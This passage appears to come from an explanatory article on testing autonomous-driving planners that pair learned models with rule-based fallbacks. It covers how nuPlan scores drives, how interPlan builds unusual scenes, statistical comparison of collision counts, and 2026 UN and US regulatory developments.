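The test scenes should include some that are unfamiliar to the training data and, separately, some that break the assumptions behind the rules:

| | Rules' assumptions hold | Rules' assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar recordings | A queue at a red light | A car behind accelerates, but the rules forecast a constant velocity |
| Few or no similar recordings | A child runs out near a bus, where a rule already limits speed | A wreck beside a solid line, with an absolute ban on crossing it |

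The rules should help most in scenes where recordings are few and the rules' assumptions hold. Tests in scenes where recordings are plentiful and those assumptions are false show how much damage an unnecessary handover to the rules can do.

Engineers can test a system on unfamiliar scenes by keeping a whole city out of its training data. *Towards learning-based planning* describes a planner trained only in Las Vegas. In reactive traffic, it scored 57 out of 100 there, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Engineers should not select the test scenes using the system's own measure of unfamiliarity, because that would leave out the unfamiliar scenes it fails to detect.

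Engineers can test the rules by listing every assumption behind them, such as dry-road braking or constant velocity, and building scenes that break each one. Someone who did not write the rules is more likely to spot the assumptions that the rule writers take for granted.

Selecting scenes where one planner failed biases the comparison. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) tests a safety filter on ordinary benchmark scenes and also on 68 scenes chosen because the unfiltered planner collided in all of them. The filter cannot raise the collision rate in those 68 scenes because it is already 100%. Any new collisions that the filter causes will show up only in the ordinary scenes.

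A planner may also fail because of faults in the simulator. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the simulation was at fault, for example because the car began the scene off the road or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In 8, the simulated traffic was unrealistically dangerous. In 13, the planner made basic errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The last 10 involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges, and the researchers traced many of these to limits of the simulated traffic too.

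### How nuPlan scores a drive

nuPlan gives each drive a score between 0 and 1, which papers usually multiply by 100. The score is a weighted average multiplied by several penalty factors:

score = (product of penalty factors) × (5·T + 5·P + 4·S + 2·C) / 16

T is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to a possible collision, and otherwise 0. P is the car's progress divided by the human's. S falls as speeding gets worse, and C is 1 only if the whole drive is comfortable. The penalty factors are 1 unless one of these things happens:

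| Event | Factor |
|---|---|
| At-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian | 0 |
| One at-fault collision with an object such as a cone | 0.5 |
| More than one such collision with objects | 0 |
| Leaving the drivable area | 0 |
| Driving 2 to 6 metres against oncoming traffic | 0.5 |
| Driving more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic | 0 |
| Too little progress | 0 |

A car that covers half the human's distance and is otherwise perfect scores 13.5/16, or 84 out of 100, as long as it stays above the progress threshold. *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges that these measures reward conservative driving. Any at-fault collision with a person or vehicle scores zero, whether at 5 km/h or 50. One uncomfortable emergency stop lowers the score by 12.5 points, so avoiding a collision offsets about eight such stops.

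The benchmark also doesn't penalise the car when another vehicle hits it from behind. A fallback that brakes hard for no reason may lose points for comfort, but not for the rear-end crash that follows. Crashes of this kind led to the Zoox recall, so a safety claim should cover all collisions, not only those the benchmark counts as at-fault.

### How interPlan builds unusual scenes

For interPlan, Hallgarten and colleagues changed ordinary nuPlan scenes by hand or with simple rules. They kept the starting state of the planner's car and added cones, parked vehicles, stopped buses or crashed cars. Pedestrians at bus stops step out as the planner's car approaches, so the planner always has a chance to react.

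In 30 of the 80 scenes, the researchers instead changed the destination so the car had to change lanes. They added traffic to the lanes at three densities. Some of the simulated drivers brake as soon as the car starts to enter their lane, while more assertive ones react only when it is fully in the lane.

PDM-Closed never reached the goal lane in the lane-change scenes, but it scored 62 at all three densities because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. Mosaic's scores of 62 to 65 in these scenes therefore don't show whether it changed lanes. A report should give both the average score and the share of drives that completed the task.

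Le Large and colleagues report that a replay of the human's recorded drive scores only 14.76 on interPlan. Neither their paper nor the one that introduced interPlan explains why, but the low score is probably due to how the scenes were built. The human drove before the wreck and extra pedestrians were added, so the replay can drive straight into the wreck and doesn't brake for those pedestrians. It also follows the old route. Reactive traffic makes this worse, because other cars no longer move as they did in the recording and the replay can't respond to them. Even in the unaltered Val14 scenes, reactive traffic lowers the replay's score by about 13 points.

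The figure of 14.76 therefore doesn't measure how well a human would drive in these scenes, and Mosaic's 54.10 doesn't mean that it drives better than a human. A fair comparison would need people to drive the altered scenes in a simulator.

The Mosaic results cover ten scenes of each type, so one scene can change a type's average by up to 10 points. Mosaic's average of 29.80 at the crash sites could come from three nearly perfect drives and seven zeros. If two systems were equally good and differed in only three scenes, one or the other would score higher in all three by chance a quarter of the time.

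More scenes don't always provide more independent evidence. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses a variant of interPlan with 80 scenes, made by applying eight templates to each of ten base scenes. If a planner handles one street badly, it may fail in all eight versions. An analysis should therefore treat the eight versions of each base scene as one group.

### What to report together

A parked car never causes a collision by driving, so a low collision count means little by itself. A safety claim should report five things from the same runs:

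- **Collisions:** How many there were, at what speed, with whom, and who was at fault.
- **Progress:** How far the car got along its route, and how often it completed the task.
- **Passiveness:** How often it drove much more slowly than a competent human would. Vitelli and colleagues count an event when the car is more than 5 m/s slower than the human was and has also fallen behind.
- **Use of the fallback:** How many times it took over, and for what share of the time.
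- **Need for the fallback:** How often the learned planner would have failed without it.

A recording of a human driver is not always a good standard for measuring progress. *Plan-R1* (2025) shows a recorded driver who speeds and two learned planners that copy the speeding. A car that kept to the speed limit there would seem to make less progress.

To measure how often the fallback was needed, engineers can return to each takeover in simulation, leave the learned planner in control and see what happens. Here are some invented results for 1,000 takeovers:

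| | Learned planner would have crashed | Learned planner would not have crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback did not crash | 60 | 925 |
| Fallback crashed | 10 | 5 |

The fallback reduced crashes from 70 to 15. But 930 of its takeovers were unnecessary, and 5 of those caused new crashes. Engineers should also count crashes in which the fallback never took over, since those show what the detector missed.

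### Whether the difference could be chance

With Mosaic's stricter check, at-fault collisions in the 1,118 Val14 scenes fell from 25 for each original planner to 16. Repeating a simulation may give the same result every time, but a different sample of scenes would give different counts. If the counts a and b were independent, the size of the difference in standard errors (the typical variation due to chance) would be

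z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

The difference between 25 and 16 collisions is 9/√41, or about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time. Without any check, Mosaic had 40 collisions, and the difference between 40 and 16 is 24/√56, or about 3.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large or larger about once in 750 comparisons. The evidence that checking helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Mosaic's check is better than the planners' own.

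But both systems drove the same scenes, so the counts are not independent. A paired analysis ignores the scenes in which both systems collided and compares those in which only one did. The result depends on how many collisions they shared:

| Scenes where both collided | Only the original planner | Only Mosaic | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 15 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 9 | 0 | 3.0 |

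Le Large and colleagues don't report the overlap. If the original planners also collided in the ten scenes where the researchers judged Mosaic's collision unavoidable, the difference is at least 2.0 standard errors, noticeably stronger evidence than the unpaired figure. Ideally, someone who didn't know which system was driving would inspect both systems' collisions, because excusing only one system's collisions would bias the comparison.

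### What 150 miles on the road can show

SafetyNet drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco. Vitelli and colleagues don't give a collision count for the drive, but even a count of zero would be weak evidence of safety. If collisions happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in 150 miles is e^(−150r). This falls to 5% when r is about 3/150, or 0.02, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after a drive without collisions would be about one per 50 miles.

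In simulation, SafetyNet had about one collision every 217 miles. To show on the road that the rate is no higher than that, the car would need to drive about 650 miles without a collision. To support a claim of no more than one serious crash per million miles, it would need to drive about 3 million miles without one. These figures assume that the software stays the same and that safety drivers don't prevent any collisions.

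The test provides even less evidence about the fallback, which controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time, or around 12 miles at the car's average speed. With no collisions in those 12 miles, the upper bound on the fallback's own collision rate would be about one every 4 miles. Simulation and track tests can concentrate on takeovers, so they test a fallback much more efficiently.

### What regulators require of a fallback

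On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month. But the formal notification from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July, and countries can still object to the regulation or decline to apply it, so its adoption in June doesn't make it binding everywhere.

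UN News reports that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The standard presumably also applies while the fallback is driving, so a car that avoids every collision could still fall short if it waits behind every wreck.

To decide whether a car should brake in its lane or pull over, engineers have to consult the regulation's specific fallback requirements, because a general standard like this doesn't settle the question. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that these requirements changed between the April draft and the final June version, so a claim of compliance should refer to the final text.

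A parallel UN proposal would require manufacturers to write a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe) and to keep monitoring cars after release (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on a draft of this proposal, partly to decide how it might relate to future US rules.

The US has not finished a federal performance standard of its own. In a July 2026 press release, NHTSA said only that work had begun. Just Auto reports that the planned rules would cover performance in real-world operating environments. Some of the agency's other proposals would remove requirements written for human drivers. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2026) would drop the gear display requirement for vehicles without manual controls. Another proposal would drop the requirement for hand and foot brake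 controls but keep the limits on stopping distance. Until a performance standard takes effect, a company can't cite compliance with one as evidence that its fallback is safe, although NHTSA can still act against defective systems and oversee recalls.

### Questions for a reviewer

- Does the combination beat the rules alone, as well as the learned planner alone?
- Did the learned planner have the same emergency brake in the comparison?
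- Who chose the scenes, and did they choose them because one planner had failed there?
- Which scenes break the assumptions behind the rules?
- Did engineers tune any threshold or weight on the test scenes?
- Does the planner choose its plans with a copy of the benchmark's own scoring formula?
- Is the combination still safer when both systems make equal progress?
- How many collisions does the claim rest on, and in how many scenes did both systems collide?
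- How many takeovers were necessary, and how many caused a crash?
- Which sensors and forecasts do the planner and the check share?
- What happens to traffic if the whole fleet uses its last resort at once?
- Has the software changed since the test?
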